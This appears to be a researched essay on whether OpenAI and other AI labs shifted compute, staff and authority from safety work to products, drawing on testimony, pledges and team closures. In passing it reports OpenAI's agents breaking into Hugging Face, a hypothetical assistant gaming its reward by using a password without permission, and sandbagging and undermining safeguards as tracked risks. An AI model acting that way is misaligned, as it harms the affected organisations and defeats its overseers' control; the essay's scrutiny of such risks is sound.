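# Has AI safety work lost out to products and marketing? The cases, the public records and the proposed rules

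## Safety work, marketing narratives and the records that show a shift

Companies that build advanced AI systems also employ people to study and prevent the harm those systems might cause. Since 2024, some of those people, along with journalists and campaign groups, have said that the companies were diverting resources from this work to products or to looking responsible in public. Many of these complaints concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and several of its former leaders and staff testified under oath in a 2026 lawsuit. The same questions arise at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI.

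Safety work covers alignment research, risk testing, safeguards, and the staff and reviews that can delay or stop a release. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The 56 items on OpenAI's *Research and releases* page in November 2026 include automated attacks on the company's own models to find weak safeguards, monitors that read a model's internal activity, investigations of influence operations that used AI, and new protections for teenagers. This work ranges from something close to basic science to something closer to policing fraud. A company could therefore expand some kinds of safety work while cutting others, and its critics and its press office could both cite accurate evidence.

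### Five things safety work can lose

Safety work depends on compute, staff, time before a release, authority to delay it, and freedom to publish. A company can take away one of these and keep the rest.

Compute is the computing capacity that a company uses to train, test and run AI models. Safety researchers need it because they experiment on large models, and because the monitor that watches a model is often a model too. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put the cost of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, inference being the running of a model as opposed to its training. Capacity spent that way cannot serve customers. (The figure has nothing to do with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing resources to a single safety team.)

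Staff can stop doing safety work without leaving the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for the very capable systems it aims to build.) According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve the team. Its members could look for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell saw none that offered the work she wanted to do, so she left. A colleague who stayed and moved to other work would still be included in OpenAI's headcount.

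A shorter time before release does not by itself show that a company tested less thoroughly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives more frequent launches as a reason to rely on automated tests that can keep pace, with deeper checks by experts from time to time. Automation might give the same coverage in fewer days, or it might make testing less thorough. Companies also sometimes add time for safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI afterwards paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that researchers' work would wait for as long as it took to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

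Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to delay a model over safety concerns. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". Company leadership also appoints the group's members and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's 2025 rules spread the power a little wider, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), which lists sign-off by the chief executive, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the board. A company can still hold back a model when its safety group has little formal power. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI wrote that a model now needs a safety review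 to advance from one stage to the next, and that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

The loss of freedom to publish is the hardest to measure, because a paper that never appears leaves no public trace. The closest recent complaint comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports their warning that the firings could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts. Their complaint is more about speaking up than about publishing papers, and OpenAI still publishes unflattering material. Its November list includes six reports on misaligned behaviour by its own models and an account of unauthorised activity that affected Australian government websites.

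### Product goals and public-relations goals

Product goals and marketing both compete with safety work for resources, and critics often fail to distinguish the two. A product goal is a feature or a launch date. Suppose a company has promised to release a voice assistant on 1 June. In May, it moves eight engineers from testing the assistant for dangerous medical advice to fixing the lag in its speech.

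A public-relations goal is about how the company looks. For example, the same company might have a hearing before legislators in a week and tell its safety researchers to put aside a half-finished study and build a demonstration in which the assistant politely refuses to help make a bomb. The researchers are still on the safety team, and the demonstration may be accurate, but the study doesn't get done.

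A marketing narrative is a public account of a company or model meant to win customers, investors or goodwill, and it can be true. Safetywashing is presenting ordinary capability gains or public relations as progress on safety.

There is much more evidence about product goals than about marketing motives. Launches have dates, and moving a team or a block of compute leaves schedules and emails behind. Few people write down that they did something for appearances, so critics usually infer it from timing. For example, Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation in September 2026. The campaign scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that the appointment looks like a "PR move" because it came amid an uproar over the company's safety practices. But OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general to add a director of this kind within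 a year, and that deadline was about six weeks away. The deadline explains the timing at least as well as embarrassment does, though both could have played a part.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Many of the disputed promises are in safety frameworks, the published rules in which a company sets out which model abilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces how these documents spread. The first appeared in September 2023, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and twelve companies had published theirs by December 2025. METR looked for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for halting a release. It found all nine in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind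 and Microsoft. It found six in xAI's, which lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, and a timetable for testing.

OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified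 what safeguards would be adequate.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews two internal documents, one on what the model can do and one on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. It judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because "sufficiently" leaves room for judgment, a company could become considerably less cautious without changing or breaking such a rule.

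Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a second framework to explain how its practices line up with that law and with European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

A system card, also called a model card, is the report a company publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to publishing its findings with each frontier release, meaning each release of its most advanced models. Under the framework, these disclosures cover the scope of testing, the results in each tracked area and the reasoning behind the decision to release, though OpenAI may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. Readers can compare one card with the next and notice a missing test, but they have to rely on the company's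 account of how well it ran the tests it reports.

### One edit, from proposal to changelog

Some companies also keep rules for their models in public files, with a history of every edit. Suppose a company called Fennel stores its chatbot's system prompt on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share files. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. Dana, an engineer, wants shorter answers about medicines. Dana makes a separate working copy of the files (a branch), rewrites one instruction, and saves the result as a commit.

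A commit is one recorded change to a set of files, with an author, a date and a message. GitHub compares it to saving a document, except that every save gets its own identifying code. Dana's message reads "Shorten health answers". Anyone can then open the diff, a line-by-line display of what was added and removed between two versions:

```
- For questions about doses, give the range on the label and tell the user to ask a pharmacist.
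+ For questions about doses, give the range on the label.
```

Next Dana opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before Fennel accepts it. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a pull request keeps the description, comments, commits, automated test results and diff in one place. Sam, from the safety team, asks beneath the altered line whether anyone has tried the new wording on users who hint at an overdose. Dana answers that a separate filter catches those messages. The automated tests pass, Sam approves, and Dana merges the change, which replaces the old line with the new one in the main version.

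Two weeks later Fennel updates its changelog, a publisher's list of what changed between versions. The entry reads "Health answers are now clearer and more concise." The style guide *Keep a Changelog* defines a changelog as a "curated" list of notable changes, which means somebody chooses what to include. A person who read only Fennel's changelog would not learn that the mention of the pharmacist had been removed. The diff shows the removal, and the discussion gives the reason. But the filter is outside the public files, so no outsider can check whether it works or even exists. If Dana had edited the main version directly, there would be a commit and a diff but no discussion.

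Companies can also be frank in their changelogs. In the changelog of its 2025 framework, OpenAI headed one entry "Deprioritize safety drills" and explained that it was moving to continuous testing by people or programs that play the attacker.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Most of these disputes are about whether a company moved resources away from safety, and why. Sworn testimony is the strongest evidence for this, followed by company documents, press reports from unnamed staff, public edit histories and, last, resignations. The order depends on the question. For example, an edit history is the best evidence of a rule's exact wording on a given day.

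Sworn testimony comes first because witnesses who lie risk prosecution and the other side's lawyers can question them. It can also reveal private conversations that an edit history could not. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave recorded testimony in the Musk case. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays her account that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered no.

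It is still one person's account, given in a lawsuit between competitors. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* pointed out that Musk stood to gain from hindering a rival to xAI. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict on Musk's legal claims does not settle whether each witness was right or wrong.

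Testimony also needs careful reading. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid, told the jury that a board could not accept the release of a model without a safety review. He was assuming the lawyers would prove that such a release had happened, so his answer is not evidence that it did. Dates can also be wrong. According to The Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony, OpenAI announced the end of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, at the end of 2024. But *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, by the law professor Salib (2024), discussed the team's disbanding in May of that year. Campbell may have misremembered the date, or the reporter may have condensed the testimony.

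Documents from the time do not have that weakness, and they are better than testimony for dates and amounts. They rank just below testimony here because nobody can cross-examine an email and outsiders usually see only the ones that somebody chose to release. Internal messages are the most useful. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Published documents prove what a company promised but little about what it did, unless the company admits something against its own interest. OpenAI did so in its August 2026 post, where it said that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. That fits the worry in the emails, though it doesn't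 show that managers ignored anyone.

Press reports based on unnamed staff can reveal details that seldom appear in public records, such as how many days a team had for testing. A careful reporter will have checked the story with several people, but readers cannot tell how close those people were to the decision or whether they hold grudges, and reports in two newspapers may rely on the same person. Such reports become much more credible when a document or a named witness later supports them.

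Public edit histories are very reliable evidence of what text changed and when, and they usually show who changed it. But they contain nothing about compute or staffing, and a deleted safeguard may have a replacement elsewhere, as in the case of Fennel's filter.

The resignations of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, in May 2024 do not by themselves show that the company had given up on safety. Salib argues that they do. Both could have moved to well-paid work on making OpenAI's models more capable, and OpenAI was among the best places to work on the danger for anyone who took it seriously, so Salib concludes that they would not have left unless the company had really given up on safety. The argument makes it unlikely that the two were simply protecting their jobs, but they could have sincerely believed that OpenAI had changed course and been mistaken. By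 Salib's own account, only Leike left explicitly in protest. Leike's public statement that the team had been "struggling for compute" is better evidence than the departure, because it is a specific claim from someone who was there, and others can check it against records.

### Four views of the shift

Four explanations of this evidence are in circulation, and a person could hold more than one of them.

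- Product goals took compute, staff and time that companies had promised to safety.
- Companies reorganised safety work and moved it to other teams, but did not cut it.
- Safety claims have themselves become marketing, a way to win customers, investors and goodwill.
- Competition makes restraint too costly for any one company while its rivals press ahead.

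## The view that product goals took resources promised to safety

Critics who say that products took resources from safety usually start with OpenAI's Superalignment team, because OpenAI had publicly promised it a specific amount of resources. Critics can compare what the team received with that promise, whereas in most disputes about neglected safety work they have to argue about how much would have been enough. People who knew the team say it never got close to the promised amount.

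### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 and chose Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a cofounder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to lead it. The team was to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. The usual ways of aligning a model depend on people judging its answers, which they cannot do reliably when the model is much smarter than they are. According to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

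The team would need many chips, because it would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests caught them.

OpenAI gave itself four years and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over that period. Critics find the case unusually clear because OpenAI had said that it didn't know how to control such a system, that failure could mean extinction, and that the work deserved that much compute. They argue that if OpenAI then turned down the team's requests for chips, it had either changed its mind about the danger or put something else first.

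### Refused requests and a closed team

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in the business magazine Fortune, is the main account of what happened next. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn, on condition of anonymity, that OpenAI never set the 20% aside. The team instead drew a much smaller amount from the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

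Researchers who needed more between those reviews could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. The team, which numbered about 25 people near the end, still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But one source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

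Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, set this beside the farewell from Sutskever, who had announced his own departure days earlier and was "confident" that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. The team's two leaders had therefore given the public opposite impressions. Sutskever's praise is weak evidence because, under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, anyone who criticised the company risked losing their shares. OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would move them to other jobs.

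Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and he won his job back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, and without him the team had nobody with enough standing to win an argument over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Office politics could explain a good deal of what happened if the five are right, but if the other source is right, OpenAI was probably never on course to keep the promise, even without the fight over Altman.

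In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported that the team actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, or group of linked machines, with the worst chips. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Tech Brew shortened the account to 1% to 2% "on the oldest hardware", leaving out "most". An old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, so even 1% to 2% may overstate the team's share, depending on how the four people were counting.

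Farrow and Marantz also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did say that, it is the most damaging detail in the affair. Leike told them on the record that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". thezvi finds the broken promise so objectionable because OpenAI made the offer on its own initiative, people based decisions on it, and the company then called it unrealistic. On this argument, the researchers lost something even if no manager took any chips away from them, because some might have gone elsewhere had they known.

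### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. An example with invented figures shows why the metric matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023. Giving 20 of them to the work for all four years would total 80 unit-years (a unit-year is one unit running for one year). A team that had 2 units and closed after ten months would have used 2 × 10/12, or about 1.7 unit-years, which is roughly 2% of that total.

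This may not be a breach, although it looks like one, because the source told Kahn that the team did not know whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The table applies each reading to the same invented company. The figures for the back-loaded reading are assumed to be 2 units in each of the first three years and 14 in the last.

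| Reading of the pledge | Total over four years (unit-years) | Due after ten months | Shortfall if the team had 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units throughout | 80 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| 5 units throughout | 20 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 units for three years, then 14 | 20 | 1.7 | None |

On the back-loaded reading, the team was exactly on schedule when OpenAI closed it. Only a schedule could show when the company broke its promise, and the team apparently never saw one. Even on the most demanding reading, OpenAI could still have caught up in May 2024 by averaging about 25 units over the 38 months left before the four years end in July 2027. If the invented company had stayed at 2 units until December 2026, it would now need about 125 units for the last seven months. That is more than its entire capacity in 2023, though a company that had grown enough since then might be able to provide that much.

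The New Yorker's 1% to 2% is also a share of the company's compute, while OpenAI had promised a share of what it had secured by July 2023. If the invented company had doubled its capacity to 200 units, 2% of that would be 4 units, or 4% of the original base. Capacity would have had to grow tenfold for 2% to equal the promised 20 units. Kahn's sources used the July 2023 base and still said that the team never got close to 20% of it.

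OpenAI's announcement was also unclear about whose compute counts towards the 20%. At the top, it linked the 20% to the new Superalignment team's effort. Further down, it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so work by those other teams could count towards the total. But if the Superalignment team had 2 units, the others would have needed 18 to reach 20. It is hard to believe that they had nine times as much as the team OpenAI called its "chief basic research bet".

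The New Yorker's account also weakens the reading that OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. An executive who expected that could have asked Leike to be patient, but according to the magazine, Murati told him that the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI can argue that it has not broken the pledge as written, because the wording is loose and the deadline has not passed. It has a much weaker defence against the charge that it let researchers expect far more than it gave them.

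### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded publicly to Leike. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn summarised their plans as putting much more emphasis on testing the models the company was developing and less on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful models safe.

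There is a reasonable case for that choice, because methods that work on real models may carry over to stronger ones better than ideas about systems nobody has built. But the Superalignment team was also running experiments, and OpenAI had said in 2023 that researchers could study many of these problems on existing models. A preference for testing explains why managers might have wanted work different from the team's, but it doesn't show whether they delivered the compute.

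OpenAI gave its fullest public answer on the 20% that summer, after five US senators wrote to Altman. Their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise, which now covered "safety-related research over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

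The promise had become vaguer within a year. In 2023, OpenAI pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Kwon broadened the subject, but the senators had already done so by asking about "AI safety". The change could still make the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI had originally said that the new team's work came on top of its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If research for those efforts also counts, the company could reach 20% without devoting any extra compute to superintelligence alignment. Figures for each team's use of compute would show whether it did.

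OpenAI also disputes the claim that it kept its better hardware for work that made money. A shortage of chips on the safety team does not show that the missing chips went to products. The researchers believed they did, according to The New Yorker, but they may not have seen the whole budget. McGrew ran research, and the chips he refused to Leike's team could have gone to experiments or to training the next model. A critic would answer that the next model is the next product. That is fair for a company that sells access to its models, although it means counting much of the company's work as product work.

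### AGI Readiness and the question about Microsoft's computers

Five months after Superalignment ended, OpenAI announced that it would also dissolve its AGI Readiness team. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving and said the company would move its staff to other teams, Fortune (2024) reported. Brundage had joined in 2018 and had run OpenAI's policy research. He wanted more time for research and more independence, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, and he thought the remaining gaps in the world's preparations were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* adds his warning that OpenAI would make bad decisions if its staff gave in to groupthink.

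None of this shows that a product manager wanted the team's budget. Brundage chose to leave, and OpenAI could have presented the closure as a routine reorganization after his departure. But it could also have appointed a successor, and Rosie Campbell's testimony in the Musk trial is a reason to think its interest in the work had faded. She told the jury that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there. She had also worried that the directors who joined after the fight over Altman lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

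The AGI Readiness team had paid particular attention to concentrations of power, in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capabilities. The Mendocino Voice reported Campbell's testimony that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without "that kind of work". Such policy research needs people and access to decision-makers, but few chips. A shortage of compute therefore explains very little about why managers closed AGI Readiness, though it can explain why they limited Superalignment's resources. If products displaced the AGI Readiness team, they did so by taking up the company's attention.

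In cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that AI development required massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. The question points to a common defence of OpenAI's commercial work, which is that the company must build the most advanced AI to steer it, and needs money to pay for the enormous amounts of compute involved. On this view, products fund safety work even if they also compete with it for resources. Campbell acknowledged that developing commercial AI products required the compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

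Her answer is convincing for her own team, which could have kept studying concentrations of power without any new data centres. It is less convincing for Superalignment, because Leike's researchers needed advanced models and a great many chips, and in 2023 an AI company with customers was one of the few places that could offer both. But if the company defends its products on the grounds that they pay for safety work, it should be able to show that safety work got its share of the proceeds. On Kahn's evidence, the Superalignment team did not get its share. The reported parts of Campbell's testimony concern her team and the company's general direction, and include no figures for compute.

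### Mission Alignment

Some of AGI Readiness's projects were to move to the Mission Alignment team, according to Beebom. Altman had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead that team. In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported, in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, that OpenAI had disbanded this team too and moved all seven employees to other teams, and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, reported that Achiam would still work in that role to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, linked the closure to a wider effort to spread safety and mission work across the research and product groups.

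The critics care more about the repeated closures than about the seven jobs involved. When OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, another team was ready to take over some of its projects. About sixteen months later, OpenAI closed that team too. Each move looks harmless by itself, since the staff stay and the work supposedly continues. But after two moves, an outsider can't easily tell whether anyone is still doing the work.

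On its own, the Mission Alignment case is weak evidence for the charge. OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission, not to test models or invent safeguards. "Alignment" in the team's name referred to the company's purpose and not necessarily to the technical problem that Leike's team had worked on. The Platformer columnist disclosed having a boyfriend at Anthropic, a direct competitor, though other outlets repeated the news and nobody seems to have disputed it.

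The team's leader, Achiam, did not complain either. He testified in the Musk trial in May 2026, three months after losing the team, and was one of several witnesses who rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned safety in pursuit of profit. He said Musk had once called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's own commitment to AI safety (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). Achiam still worked for OpenAI when he testified, so he had a reason to be loyal. But he was under oath, as Campbell had been, and he knew the company's safety work from the inside.

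### David Robinson and the sprint between launches

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an October essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express.

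Robinson's main complaint is that OpenAI takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He objected to its reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* sets out his demands that AI companies rely more on safety expertise from other fields and that, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers develop new science to ensure those systems will make safe choices when nobody is looking.

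Robinson blamed the culture of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence and who expect to solve problems as they arise, whereas Leike complained about a shortage of compute. A company could fix that shortage in its next quarterly budget. If Robinson is right, more compute would help only a little, because managers who are sure they can repair any damage will not wait for the results of safety research. They could also cut corners in good faith, without ever deciding that a product mattered more than safety.

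OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It has done both. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is the better example, because OpenAI acted before release. It paused training for two weeks only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Robinson criticised this habit of responding after the event. The company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

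### An earlier case at Microsoft

The charge is older than Superalignment. In March 2023, four months before OpenAI made its pledge, the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. Microsoft had already moved most of the team elsewhere in a reorganisation the previous autumn. In a recording of a meeting about that change, an executive told staff that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

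On that recording, a manager linked the reorganisation to the speed of product launches, which makes the Microsoft case stronger in one respect than the later ones. With Superalignment, critics had to infer the link from refused requests and from what researchers believed about the good chips. Microsoft replied that it remained committed to responsible AI. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set rules for the whole company, and said it had added responsible AI staff to its product teams. The company could therefore have had more people assigned to responsible AI after the layoffs than before the team began to shrink. It is harder to tell from outside whether those people could slow down a product as well as a separate team could.

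### What the cases share, and who is speaking

In all the team closures, a company had set up a group with a public purpose, broke it up within a few years, and maintained that the work would continue elsewhere. None of the groups had a guaranteed budget that it could defend when a manager wanted the resources for a product launch. Superalignment came closest, since it was promised a percentage of resources, but without a schedule for receiving them. No other group had a numerical promise, so this is the only case in which critics can accuse a company of withholding a promised amount. In the others, they have to argue that the company should have kept the team.

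The most specific facts about Superalignment come from unnamed people, including the refusals of flex compute, McGrew's and Murati's roles in those refusals, the share of 1% to 2% and the old chips. Kahn said the sources feared for their jobs or their shares. Altman later said that he had not known about the exit terms and was embarrassed by them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares under them. Even so, the sources' fear gave them a better reason to stay anonymous than most leakers have. But Kahn's half-dozen sources and The New Yorker's four may include some of the same people.

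The on-the-record evidence is broader but vaguer. OpenAI published the pledge under its own name, Leike described the shortage in his own posts, Campbell testified to the company's drift towards products, and Robinson signed his essay. Together, these are good evidence that some safety staff at OpenAI lacked compute, time or influence while the company was rushing products out. Estimates of how much less Leike's team received than it was promised still rely on the unnamed sources. Leike ran the team and could presumably give a figure, but his posts on leaving said only that his researchers were sometimes struggling for compute.

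## The view that safety work was reorganised, not cut

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, each time saying that the staff or their work would move elsewhere in the company. Critics treat the closures as evidence of neglect. Companies answer that the same people can do the same work, and perhaps do it better, alongside the researchers who build the models. If they are right, counting closed teams is a poor way to measure how much safety work is being done.

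### The case for embedded staff

OpenAI made this argument in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research organisations. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Amelia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

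Faults are easier to fix when safety specialists find them early. Suppose researchers train an assistant by rewarding it whenever it finishes a job. In the first week, a safety specialist in the group notices that the assistant also earns the reward when it finishes by using a password without permission. The group changes the reward that afternoon. A separate safety team that receives the finished model a month before launch might find the same fault, but by then the company has to retrain the model, add a filter that may not work, or postpone the launch. Colleagues will resist any of these much more than they would have resisted a change in the first week.

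Separate teams can also end up ignored. After the Superalignment team closed in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping it apart from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". A safety team needs other people to give it information and act on its findings, and they may do neither if they see it as an obstacle. The same article said critics had good reason to be sceptical, because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Sam Altman.

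Chen's memo gave a further reason for the merger. OpenAI was training models faster and release cycles had "come down greatly", so coordinating safety work was harder than ever, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). This is a sensible reason to put people closer together. It also supports part of the critics' case, since the safety organisation had to adapt to the pace of releases. An embedded specialist can keep up with a fast-moving group more easily than an outsider can, but shares the group's deadline and probably its boss.

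There is some evidence that work continued after the teams closed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also said other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done. "Some" could mean most of it or very little. The 200 also include people who write rules for how models should behave and people who conduct investigations, so the figure could hold steady even if research on controlling future AI shrank.

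Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI contained many accusations about safety, but OpenAI won because the jury found that he had waited too long to sue. The jury made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, let alone on whether its safety teams had enough staff or influence. The verdict therefore gives little support to the view that safety work was reorganised, not cut.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

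OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

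An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The statement did not name these leaders. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier version and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

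The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. In both, different senior people are in charge of different dangers, the work continues, and Scandinaro is not running it. He stayed at OpenAI and turned to the risks of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian report on the Financial Times story. The accounts disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team.

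Perhaps little changed in July 2026 except that the Preparedness team lost its coordinator, which the newspaper described as the end of the team and OpenAI as a change of personnel. OpenAI had told reporters in 2025, after an earlier head of Preparedness moved on, that the work was spread across several teams. But Kolter had listed Preparedness as a distinct group in his testimony only two months before the July change. OpenAI had also thought the coordinator's job important enough to recruit Scandinaro from Anthropic in February, and he held it for about six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said that he and Scandinaro would work on changes across the whole company.

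The list of subjects in OpenAI's denial matters more than the word "team". They are the same three areas that its safety framework formally tracks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also listed five areas that might cause severe harm but did not yet qualify for tracking:

- working autonomously over long periods
- deliberately underperforming in tests, known as sandbagging
- replicating and adapting without human help
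- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

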